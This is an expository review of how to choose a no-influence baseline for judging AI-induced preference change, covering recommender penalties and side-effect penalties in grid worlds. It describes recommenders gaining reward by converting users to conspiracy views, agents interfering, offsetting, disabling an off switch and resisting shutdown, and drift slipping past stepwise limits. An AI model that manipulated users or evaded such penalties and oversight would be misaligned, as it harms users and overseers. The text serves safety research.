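# Choosing the no-influence baseline for judging AI-induced preference change

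## Why judging influence on preferences needs a point of comparison

Software that chooses what people read, watch or hear can also affect what they want. Researchers have tried to measure that effect and to train systems not to exploit it. Much of the work concerns recommender systems, the programs that pick and order items for each user, such as the videos in a feed. Some of it belongs to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. All of this work needs a baseline, which is the set of preferences, or the course of preferences over time, used as the comparison when judging a system's influence.

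Ines, an imaginary user of a video app, mostly watches cooking videos in January, with a little local news. By June she wants political commentary, and cooking videos bore her. Did the app's recommender change her preferences?

Comparing Ines's preferences now with those she had in January shows that they changed, but not whether the recommender changed them. The result would be the same if she had deleted the app on the first day and changed anyway. Suppose there was an election in May and her sister joined a campaign, so that without the app Ines would have picked up the same taste for politics from the radio. In that case, the recommender made no difference compared with never having the app. Suppose also that a feed of randomly drawn videos would have shown her so much football and gardening that she never became interested in politics. Compared with that feed, the recommender changed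 her preferences a great deal.

The facts about Ines and the app are the same in all three answers. Like "Ines is taller", the claim "The system changed her preferences" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a comparison. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) present "relative to what?" as a question that anyone who alleges influence has to answer.

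### Preferences, policies and counterfactuals

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. Economists often infer preferences from people's choices (revealed preferences), while other researchers ask people directly (stated preferences). The two methods can give different results, since people do not always report honestly and the wording of a question affects the answer.

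Formal models are narrower. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and each item of content as another list, *x*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to that user at that time. The subscript is needed because the same video can be worth a lot to Ines in June and nothing in January. The sequence *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on is her preference trajectory.

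A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. A recommender's policy takes the record of what the user has seen and clicked and returns the next list of items. Since what Ines sees affects what she likes next, a different policy can give her a different trajectory.

A counterfactual is what would have happened if something had been different. Here, it is usually the trajectory under a policy that was not run. Nobody can observe it for Ines, because she lived through the spring only once. Researchers have to simulate it with a model of the user, or give other people a different treatment and compare averages.

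### The candidate baselines

- The *starting-preference baseline* is the person's preferences when the system began to operate, held fixed. For Ines, that means January.
- The *no-AI baseline* is the preferences she would have had if the system had never acted. Work on side effects calls it the inaction baseline.
- The *stepwise baseline* is what would have followed if the system had done nothing at its latest step, starting from where things stood just before it. It therefore moves along with events.
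- The *random-policy baseline* is the preferences she would have developed under a system that acts at random.
- The *default-policy baseline* is the preferences she would have developed under a chosen reference system, such as last year's ranking algorithm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, recommend a default policy that is trustworthy.
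- The *normative baseline* is the preferences she would reach through a process that people judge to be good, such as deliberation with other citizens. For AI in education, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest a comparison with a human tutor.

Several of these baselines come from research on agents that disturb their surroundings while carrying out a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines in small simulated worlds. A poor choice of baseline led agents to stop changes they had not caused (interference) or to undo their own effects (offsetting).

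The word "natural" refers to different baselines in two papers by Carroll and colleagues. In the 2022 paper, "natural preference shifts" are those that happen under a random recommender, which is a random-policy baseline. In the 2024 paper, the "natural" evolution is the one under a policy of doing nothing, which is a no-AI baseline. The difference matters because a random feed might well leave Ines with different tastes than she would have had with no app at all.

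### Measuring, scoring and limiting

Researchers also put baselines to different uses, and the use matters as much as the choice.

One use of a baseline is to measure influence. A researcher estimates how a person's preferences would develop under the system and under the baseline, then reports the distance between the two trajectories. This measurement does not change how the system behaves. A large distance also does not show that anyone did wrong. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change from permissible preference change, and both from manipulation.

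A baseline can also supply the preferences used to score outcomes. To score how good it was to show Ines a given video during training, designers can use her baseline preferences instead of the obvious candidate, her preferences at the time. The system is then rewarded for showing her political commentary in June only to the extent that she would have valued it with the preferences she had in January, or with those she would have had without the app. Farquhar and colleagues train systems on this principle so that the system has no incentive to change her preferences. They say explicitly that her preferences may still shift as a side effect of the system's other behavior.

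The remaining use is to limit what the system may do. Kanwal and Tran write θₜ for the person's preferences at time *t*, π for the policy under consideration and π₀ for the reference policy, and define the divergence between them as

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

where E is the expected value and *d* is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if Δ(t) stays under a cap at every step and the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within a budget. The cap rules out sudden jumps, and the budget rules out slow drift that adds up. Within those limits (and several others that they propose) the system may pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being.

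Because this formula compares expected preferences, it could show no divergence at all for a system with even odds of pushing Ines towards either of two opposite extremes. One of the objectives in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper avoids this problem by requiring the entire probability distribution of trajectories to match the one under inaction. That limit is far stricter because it allows no divergence between the two distributions.

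The same baseline can produce quite different systems, depending on how it is used. A researcher can use Ines's January preferences to measure how far her preferences have drifted. If the system is instead scored on how well it satisfies her January preferences, it will serve them even if she disagrees with them in June. If they are used as a strict limit, the system can run only if her preferences don't change.

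### Why a system can gain by changing its users

Designers need baselines partly because a system rewarded for pleasing people often has an incentive to change what pleases them. Many recommenders are rewarded for engagement, such as clicks, and some are trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a policy to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. Each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, and her later preferences depend partly on what the system shows her now. A policy that steers her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy can therefore collect more reward than one that serves the preferences she already has.

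Preferences can be easy to satisfy for ordinary reasons. Carroll and colleagues (2022) mention that some tastes may have more content available than others, and that a strong taste for one kind of thing can bring more engagement than a mild interest in several. Farquhar and colleagues point to predictability, because a recommender does better when it can guess what the user will click.

In a toy example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and at each step a system can show him some or do nothing. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him some, because he still hates them. But that showing also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one gains 100 points. The system breaks even after two showings and is ahead after three. Over any horizon longer than two steps (the horizon is the period over which the system adds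 up its reward), the highest-scoring policy is therefore to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy theories.

The system needs no concept of manipulation for this to happen, because Bob's reactions are part of the environment and training favours whatever works in that environment. Shortening the horizon helps in Bob's case, since a system optimised only for the next step gains nothing from the later reward. But a system optimised only for the next click may still choose clickbait, because the user stops trusting its recommendations only later, beyond that horizon.

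Engagement figures can't show whether the recommender has changed Ines's tastes. Even if it had completely replaced them, it would still look successful as long as she kept clicking. To detect the change, someone has to compare her current preferences with preferences from outside the recommender's feedback loop, either those she had in January or those she would have had if events had gone differently.

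### Preferences also move without AI

People's preferences change even without an AI system's influence. This makes choosing a baseline harder, because the preferences people start with can differ from those they would later have had without the system, and not every change is the system's doing. Kanwal and Tran review decades of evidence that preferences change. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and the approval of their peers, and older adults to close relationships. Hunger changes how people judge risk. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their preference was weak to begin with.

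In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examined how much people's moral choices about kidney transplants can change within days. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the organ.

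Participants were asked to complete five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and those who completed all five took a little over eight days. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, four features favoured each patient. In one of these, patient A had waited nine years compared with B's seven, would work more hours after the transplant, had no violent crimes while B had two, and was of normal weight while B was underweight. Patient B had four dependants compared with A's two, would gain 15 years of life compared with A's 10,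 did not drink, and had a slightly lower chance of rejecting the kidney.

Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results cover these 404, of whom 132 finished all five sessions. People who keep taking part and paying attention may well have steadier preferences than those who drop out, so the figures could understate how much preferences changed in the full group.

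For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues treated the patient a participant chose more often as that person's usual answer, and counted departures from it. A rate of 0 per cent means the same answer every time, and 50 per cent means an even split. Average rates ran from 6 to 20 per cent and were lowest for the lopsided pairs. Departures were also more common among people who weighed many features, and somewhat more common among those who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues think these patterns show more than random noise. But the higher rates for harder pairs are weak evidence for that, because small random variation would also change answers on close calls more often than on easy ones.

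The second measure compared how people decided in different sessions. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from each session, and checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, after correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a modest but statistically clear correlation of −0.12. A model fitted to 60 answers is rough, so some disagreement is bound to be estimation error, but that error alone gives no reason to expect more disagreement between sessions further apart.

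These data do not show what percentage of people changed their decision model. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants into stable and unstable groups, but they split them at the median, so about half would count as unstable whatever their answers. Participants with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them, while those who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much importance they gave to many features. Simple AI models trained to predict participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

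It is unclear whether any of these shifts was a real change of mind. Someone who uses fewer features by the fourth session may be tired, or may have worked out what she thinks. Both would produce the same choices, and the paper concludes that choice data alone cannot distinguish them. Even with no AI system advising participants, the five rounds of hard questions were an influence, and Kanwal and Tran stress that eliciting preferences helps to form them.

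Other preferences look much steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with 530 people who had described, about 22 months earlier, how they wanted an AI language model to behave. When shown their old answers, 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences. The two results do not really conflict, because it is easier to endorse one's own general statement than to repeat a close choice between two patients without knowing that it is a repeat. But they suggest that the amount of background movement depends heavily on which preferences one asks about and how.

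This background change in preferences makes an AI system's influence harder to judge. If a chatbot had advised the participants in the kidney study between sessions and had no effect on them, comparing their later answers with their first ones would still have shown changed choices, and the chatbot would have seemed responsible.

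## Penalties for side effects: starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

The same problem arises with objects. If a household robot has finished its work and a vase in the room is broken, the robot or a child may have knocked it over. A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Researchers trying to train agents to avoid side effects have defined three baselines exactly and documented how each one goes wrong.

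A designer could never list everything the robot must leave alone, and forbidding all irreversible changes is too strict. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is on its shortest path with a robot that breaks eggs because someone asked for an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is unnecessary.

### The penalised objective

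Their solution is to charge the agent for changing things and let it decide whether the task is worth the charge. At each step *t* the agent finds the world in state *s*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ. Its total reward for that step is

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *b* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and β is a weight that the designer sets. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

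To write the baselines, let sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the state the world would be in at time *t* if the agent had acted normally up to time *k* and then done nothing.

- Starting state: bₜ = s₀
- Inaction: bₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾
- Stepwise inaction: bₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

Of the three baselines, only the stepwise one includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions. "Doing nothing" means taking a null action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In an older definition, by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, it means that the agent was never switched on. This is slightly different because an idle robot can still be in the way.

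The distance *d* is a separate choice. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to get to other states:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max( R(bₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. R equals 1 if the agent is already in *s*. In the discounted version, it shrinks with every step needed to reach *s*. In the undiscounted version, it depends only on whether the agent can reach *s*. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes far more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage.

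### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

Two small simulated worlds show what the baselines do. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi one square towards a hungry customer each time the agent acts. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt.

Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty compares every later state with the first one, in which nobody had eaten the sushi. The penalty goes up when the customer eats it, because that can't be undone. The agent can avoid this by removing the sushi from the belt as it passes, which takes no extra time. This is interference: the agent stops the customer from eating to prevent a change it had no part in. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer also eats the sushi in the world where the agent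 does nothing.

In the other world the belt carries a vase, which will fall off the end and break unless the agent lifts it off. The agent earns 50 points for doing so, and the episode lasts 20 steps. This time the inaction baseline causes the trouble. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so once the agent has lifted it off, the real world differs from the baseline and the agent is penalized at every remaining step. The agent can stop the penalty and keep the 50 points by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting. The starting-state baseline creates no such incentive here, because the vase was intact at the start.

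The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. The agent incurs a penalty for lifting the vase only once, at the same step as it receives the reward. At the next step the vase is off the belt whether or not the agent acts, so leaving it there incurs no penalty, while putting it back would be penalized as a new deviation.

But the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent sets a vase down on a moving belt. Right after that action, the vase is intact in both the real world and the baseline. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the baseline includes the breakage too. To catch such effects, Krakovna and colleagues add inaction rollouts. After each action, the designer's model simulates a future in which the agent does nothing more, once from the real state and once from the baseline state, and the penalty depends on how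 much the two futures differ. The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the real state, so the agent is penalized when it sets the vase down.

### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with every combination of baseline and distance measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. For each combination they kept whichever of eight penalty weights worked best, so a failure means that none of the eight prevented the bad behaviour. In a third world, the agent had to move a box, either into a corner where it would be stuck permanently or, by a slightly longer route, to a place from which it could be recovered. With discounted relative reachability as the distance measure, the agents behaved as follows.

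| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Keeps the vase safe | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back on the belt | Avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Avoids the corner |

The distance measure could remove a baseline's fault or add a new one. A cruder measure, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, did not lead the agent to interfere with the sushi. The starting state was going to become unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum throughout and did not affect the agent's choices. For the same reason, this measure failed in the box world under all three baselines. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. The agent can always put a lifted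 vase back, so lifting it makes no states unreachable and creates no penalty to offset.

The starting state did better as a baseline on another test, in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode early. With this baseline, none of the penalties led agents to disable the switch, probably because doing so was irreversible. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability, but not when it counted any difference.

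All of these experiments used tiny grids and a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They are good evidence that these incentives exist, since the worlds are simple enough to trace each incentive by hand. They provide little evidence about how often the incentives would matter in a richer environment.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Two of the three baselines rely on inaction, which is harmless for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a moving car. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that a driving system that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. This especially affects the stepwise baseline, which is recalculated at every moment of the journey as if the system had just stopped driving. The ordinary inaction baseline also fails if the system takes over from a human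 when the car is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues described a subtler version of the problem in 2018. On a winding road, inaction always leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car incurs no penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

In a second paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues deny that the baseline has to be safe. They say its purpose is to represent what happens by default, so that the agent is not held responsible for bad outcomes it did not cause. That fairly describes a baseline used to assign responsibility, but training can also push the agent toward the baseline. The paper's extra reward is designed so that, in a deterministic world with no task to do, no policy earns more of it than the baseline policy. Under those conditions, a baseline policy that leads to a crash would still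 earn the maximum, which is a strange result.

A side-effect penalty that uses the stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from rescuing someone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Tong and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly because it guarantees that not acting carries no penalty, which meant that leaving someone in the vat counted as neutral. In one of their grid worlds, an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal freed the trapped person in 98.7 per cent of episodes, because smashing the vat opened a shorter route. Adding the side-effect penalty cut the rate to 0.3 per cent. Adding a separate reward for improving the trapped person's situation corrected this, raising the rate to 99.8 per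 cent.

### Offsetting that people would want

Putting the vase back on the belt is perverse, but people often want an agent to undo something it has done. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. The penalty stands whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so breakage is now the default and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent never left and the vase is intact, so closing the door is worthwhile.

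For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that designers run the baseline from the beginning of the episode, although stepwise inaction had performed better in their 2018 experiments. This brings back the risk that the agent will return the vase to the belt. To address it, they propose specifying the wanted effects in the task reward. If the agent earns a point for every step in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it, breaking the vase later means fewer points. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, but they think it is reasonable to expect a task reward to reflect the task's purpose.

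Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this. A reward big enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also make it pursue the finished state and ignore any harm that comes with it. Many tasks have no finished state, only rewards that accumulate along the way. An agent that keeps receiving rewards after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. The second objection is the most serious for recommender systems, whose task never ends and which receive a reward with every click. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of achieving the goal, which the agent should leave in place, from the other effects of its actions, which it may undo. They concede that this works only for tasks with a definite goal.

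In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that some pressure to undo recent changes is useful, but that reversing old changes can do severe harm because people may have made decisions based on them. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares the result with doing nothing from the start of that window. Within the window, the agent would have a reason to close a door it had opened, but effects that appear after the window would still escape the penalty.

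### Pressure to do nothing at all

In a world sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a future very different from the baseline. A robot that crosses a room may alter next month's weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that both inaction baselines then penalise ordinary movement as heavily as real damage. If the weight β is high, the agent stays still, and if the designer lowers it until the agent moves, the penalty may be too low to prevent harm. There may be no weight that lets the agent act and still prevents harm, or the range of such weights may be so narrow that a designer who lowers β in steps skips it. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it foresees more consequences to avoid.

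*RLVP* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a different kind of penalty. It reports that agents trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, stopped succeeding at the task in every run because they learned to avoid the penalty reliably by doing nothing useful. The paper advises designers to let the outcome reward drive training, and to penalise what an agent does, never what it fails to do. Under the second part of that advice, the agent that left a person in the vat would not be penalised.

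One way to reduce the pressure is to compare ranges of outcomes instead of single ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) does this in a test world based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules make patterns of cells grow, die and move across a grid. Some levels contain spawners, which produce new cells at random, so the grid could have ended up in many different states without the agent. When an episode ends, the test lets the grid run on by itself and samples 1,000 states. It does the same for a copy of the grid that the agent never touched. For each type of cell, it then measures how much the two samples differ in how often the cell occupied each position. A region that regrows after the agent walks through it hardly affects the score, while a fragile pattern that never recovers affects it a lot. Random regions show a difference of about 10 per cent even when the agent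 has had no effect.

Wainwright and Eckersley used this baseline only for testing, because it requires a full simulation. For training they penalised agents for each cell that differed from its starting state. With larger penalties, agents tended to stop acting and never completed their goals. Where there were spawners, the penalty also led to the sushi problem, although nobody had designed the environment to produce it. It gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners so that the grid would stay as it was at the start.

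Researchers also disagree about how much chance the baseline should average over. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, with all outside disturbances averaged out, so that an agent is not held responsible for the effects of chaos. Krakovna and colleagues give an example in the 2020 paper that supports the opposite view. Suppose a person who walks into a room has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. If the baseline averages over all possible visits, the vase stays intact in nine visits out of ten, so the agent gains by stopping a person who is about to knock it over. They would rather compare with the specific course of events in which this person was going to knock over the vase. They do not know how to do that outside a simulator, where a programmer can replay the same random numbers.

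### Comparing value instead of distance

All these penalties count any departure from the baseline, or any loss of options, whether or not anyone is worse off. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized according to the mass of waste it releases. The controller may well choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Two papers from 2026 keep the baseline but compare how good the outcomes are.

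*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) scores a treatment by its outcome minus a weight times its harm rate, which is the share of patients who would have done better under a reference treatment. The designer can fix the reference in advance or take it from an existing policy. In the paper's illustration, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate. At each decision, the method makes the comparison afresh from the patient's current condition, much as the stepwise baseline does. The harm rate depends on how each patient's two possible outcomes are related, which cannot be learned from data because no patient receives both treatments at once. Li and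 colleagues therefore assume a correlation and recommend checking how far the results change under other assumptions.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw the line between benefit and detriment at the value the world would have if nobody deployed the agent. This baseline includes whatever people would go on to do without it. In a toy world with parameters chosen for illustration, the no-agent future is worth about 7.8. About 4.1 of that is the value of the starting state if it stayed as it was, and 3.7 comes from improvements people would make later. An agent that held this world at its starting state would therefore destroy almost half the value, yet it would incur no penalty under a starting-state baseline.

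They reject an agent that acts at random as a substitute for no agent. Random key presses change almost nothing in the building game Minecraft but could do severe damage in other environments, so the meaning of "no worse than random" depends on the environment. This matters for recommenders because a feed has no obvious null action. It must either show something or be blank, and even a random selection of videos can fill an hour of someone's day.

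### From vases to preferences

The penalty can also apply to influence on people if the state of someone's preferences replaces the state of the room. A video app would earn its usual reward for clicks, minus β times the distance between Ines's preferences and a baseline. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues penalised a simulated recommender in roughly this way. Each failure in the conveyor belt example has a counterpart when the penalty is applied to preferences.

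An app with a starting-state penalty interferes with changes of mind that it did not cause. Even if Ines would have taken up politics without the app, the penalty rises as she moves away from her January tastes, and the app can lower it by hiding political videos and filling her feed with cooking. How strongly it interferes depends on the distance measure, as in the sushi example. If the measure registers only whether her preferences have changed at all, ordinary fluctuation will soon push the penalty to its maximum, and the penalty will then stop affecting what the app does. A graded measure makes interference worthwhile, because the app can still lower the penalty by keeping her closer to her January tastes.

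Offsetting is a danger for any system that teaches. Suppose a tutoring program receives a reward when Ines passes a statistics exam, and a penalty for any difference between her interests and those she would have had without it. She comes to enjoy statistics as she studies. After the exam the program can earn no more reward, but it still receives a penalty every week for her new enthusiasm. It can reduce the penalty by setting her tedious exercises until the enthusiasm fades. By then she may have enrolled on a degree course, the kind of later decision that Naiff and Goel had in mind. Rewarding the program for her lasting interest, as the 2020 proposal would suggest, stops it from undoing that interest, but also rewards it for changing what she wants, which the penalty was supposed to discourage.

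Some un-teaching is desirable, though. If a chatbot has argued one side of a question all evening so that Ines can practise debating, it should finish by giving her the other side's best points. A stepwise penalty gives the chatbot no incentive to do this, for the same reason that it gave the shopper no incentive to close the door.

The stepwise baseline has a more serious problem with preferences, because it penalizes a lasting change only once. In Carroll and colleagues' toy example, Bob is converted to conspiracy theories, and the system's reward for *n* showings is 100(n − 2). Suppose we add a penalty of β for every step at which Bob's preferences differ from the baseline, and assume that he stays converted. Under the inaction baseline the penalty applies at every step, so a β of 100 keeps the system's total at −200 however long it continues. Under the stepwise baseline the penalty applies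 only when the system converts him. From then on he is a conspiracy theorist whether or not the system acts, so the difference is zero. Even with β at 1,000 the total is positive by the thirteenth showing, and for any fixed β it becomes positive if the horizon is long enough. Inaction rollouts, as Krakovna and colleagues define them, do not fix this, because they take a weighted average of future differences rather than a sum, so the penalty for a permanent change is still at most β.

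Gradual change can also escape a limit. Suppose a rule forbids an app to move Ines's interest in politics by more than three points in any month, compared with where it would have been if the app had done nothing that month. An app that moves it by two points every month never breaks the rule, yet moves it 24 points in a year, because each comparison starts from an Ines whom the app has already changed. A budget for the total, like Kanwal and Tran's, would catch the drift, but the designer would then no longer be relying on the stepwise comparison alone. The inaction baseline does measure the total change, but it requires an estimate that becomes less certain every month.

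### Where the analogy fails

Unlike a vase, Ines can have an opinion about how she is changed. She may be delighted by her interest in politics, or may have installed the app because she hoped to acquire a taste for opera. Distance from a baseline is the same whether she sought a change or it happened gradually without her noticing. In the chemical plant example, the designer can repair the penalty by specifying which kinds of waste are harmful. For preferences, the obvious judge is the person herself, but her judgement may have changed too. If the designer asks Ines in June, the app may have produced her approval. Using her January judgement instead brings back the starting-state baseline, now as the standard for judging the change. Marklund and colleagues' comparison of values does not settle which judgement to use, because they give the designer a single true reward function, which leaves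 no room for Ines's January and June judgements to disagree.

Reversibility also means something different for preferences. Relative reachability measures which states the *agent* can still bring about, which is a reasonable proxy for damage to boxes and vases. But an assistant skilled enough at persuasion could move Ines from any set of preferences to any other and back again. The undiscounted measure would then show no loss, so the penalty would be weakest for the most manipulative system. It would be better to measure what she could reach by herself, though even that leaves out whether she would ever want to go back.

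How a person's preferences change also matters, whereas it makes no difference whether someone carried a vase to the shelf or slid it there. The app could lead Ines to the same political views through a fair account of a tax proposal or an invented story about it, and a penalty that compares only her preferences would be the same in both cases.

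## A recommender penalised against initial preferences and a random feed

Anyone who wants to penalise Ines's app for changing her preferences must first estimate her actual and baseline preferences. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues carried out this whole procedure for a simulated recommender. They used two baselines together: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed under a random feed.

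### Safe shifts

In Carroll and colleagues' method, the designer lists a few preference trajectories that seem unlikely to be harmful, called safe shifts, and flags any system that takes its users far from them. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a bad change of preferences. They accept that the list is bound to be incomplete, so the method will also penalise some harmless systems. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), instead used a "safe policy", meaning a recommender whose effects the designer trusts.

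The first safe shift on their list is no shift at all. They call this starting-preference baseline very crude. Ordinary recommenders also wouldn't keep preferences fixed, as *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) shows with a simple model. In the model, each item a person consumes pulls her preferences towards it if she likes it and pushes them away if she doesn't, in proportion to how strongly she feels. Even a recommender that shows only the item closest to her tastes therefore makes them converge on that item. With the model's sensitivity parameter set to 1, a gap of 40° between her tastes and the item shrinks to about 6° after three showings.

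To keep a user's preferences near their starting point, the recommender has to choose items at random, weighted so that their effects on her preferences balance around that point. Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee that this works also assumes that she becomes less sensitive to the items over time. Keeping her preferences unchanged therefore requires the recommender to manage them continually.

### A distance based on what people choose

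The next step is to measure how far users have moved from a safe shift. Let *x*ₜ be the item that Ines chooses at time *t*, *u*ₜ her actual preferences and *b*ₜ her baseline preferences. As before, *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ is the value of the item to her. The distance is

D(u, b) = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·bₜ ]

or how much she values the things she chose, minus how much she would have valued the same things with her baseline preferences. If a political video is worth 0.9 to her in June and would have been worth 0.1 to her in January, choosing it adds 0.8 to the distance from her starting preferences.

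Carroll and colleagues subtract two of these distances from the usual reward for engagement. One uses the starting preferences *u*₀. The other uses *n*ₜ, the preferences that the user would have had at time *t* under a random feed. Because each distance contains the engagement term, the result simplifies to

Σₜ E[ (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(xₜ·uₜ) + ν₁(xₜ·u₀) + ν₂(xₜ·nₜ) ]

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights of the two penalties. What began as a penalty for changing people has become a way of scoring content, with each item rated under three sets of preferences. In their experiments the three ratings have equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. If the two weights added up to 1, the user's current preferences would drop out altogether. Above 1, the system would lose reward for pleasing her as she is now.

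The formula is convenient, but it is not a true distance, because it can be zero even when preferences have moved a long way. For example, preferences and items can be represented as directions on a circle, with an item's value equal to the cosine of the angle between the item and the preference. If a user's baseline preference is 130°, her actual preference is 230°, and she chooses an item at 180°, the item is 50° from both. It is therefore worth 0.64 under either preference, and the distance is zero even though her preference has moved 100°.

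The distance can also miss changes in Ines's preferences about things she never chooses. If her app shows her only cooking and she enjoys it as much as ever, the distance is zero even if her views on immigration have changed. A term is negative when an item suits the baseline preferences better than it suits the user's, and a negative term at one step cancels a positive one at another. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily substitute a different measure. With another measure, though, the penalty would not generally simplify into a sum of three ratings.

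### From an all-seeing user to a random feed

To allow for the changes that people undergo anyway, Carroll and colleagues look for a definition of natural change. Ideally, they say, it is how preferences would evolve if the user had direct access to all content, could take it all in, and had full control over how her preferences developed. No such user exists to supply data, so they substitute a recommender that chooses its slates (the sets of items offered at one time) at random. This at least removes any objective the recommender might have and its ability to skew the user's idea of what content is available. They add that a random feed can be seen as an approximation to having no recommender.

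These are two different things for a random feed to approximate, and it is a poor match for either.

With no recommender app, Ines would listen to the radio, talk to her sister or go to bed earlier, rather than watch randomly chosen videos. Her preferences might well be less settled in that world than "no influence" implies. Alidou, Baligács and Hazła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, studied a model in which people exchange opinions without any feed. People who broadly agree move closer together, those who broadly disagree move further apart, and the population ends up in two opposite camps. A random feed doesn't reproduce this process, and it takes up some of the time in which the process would happen.

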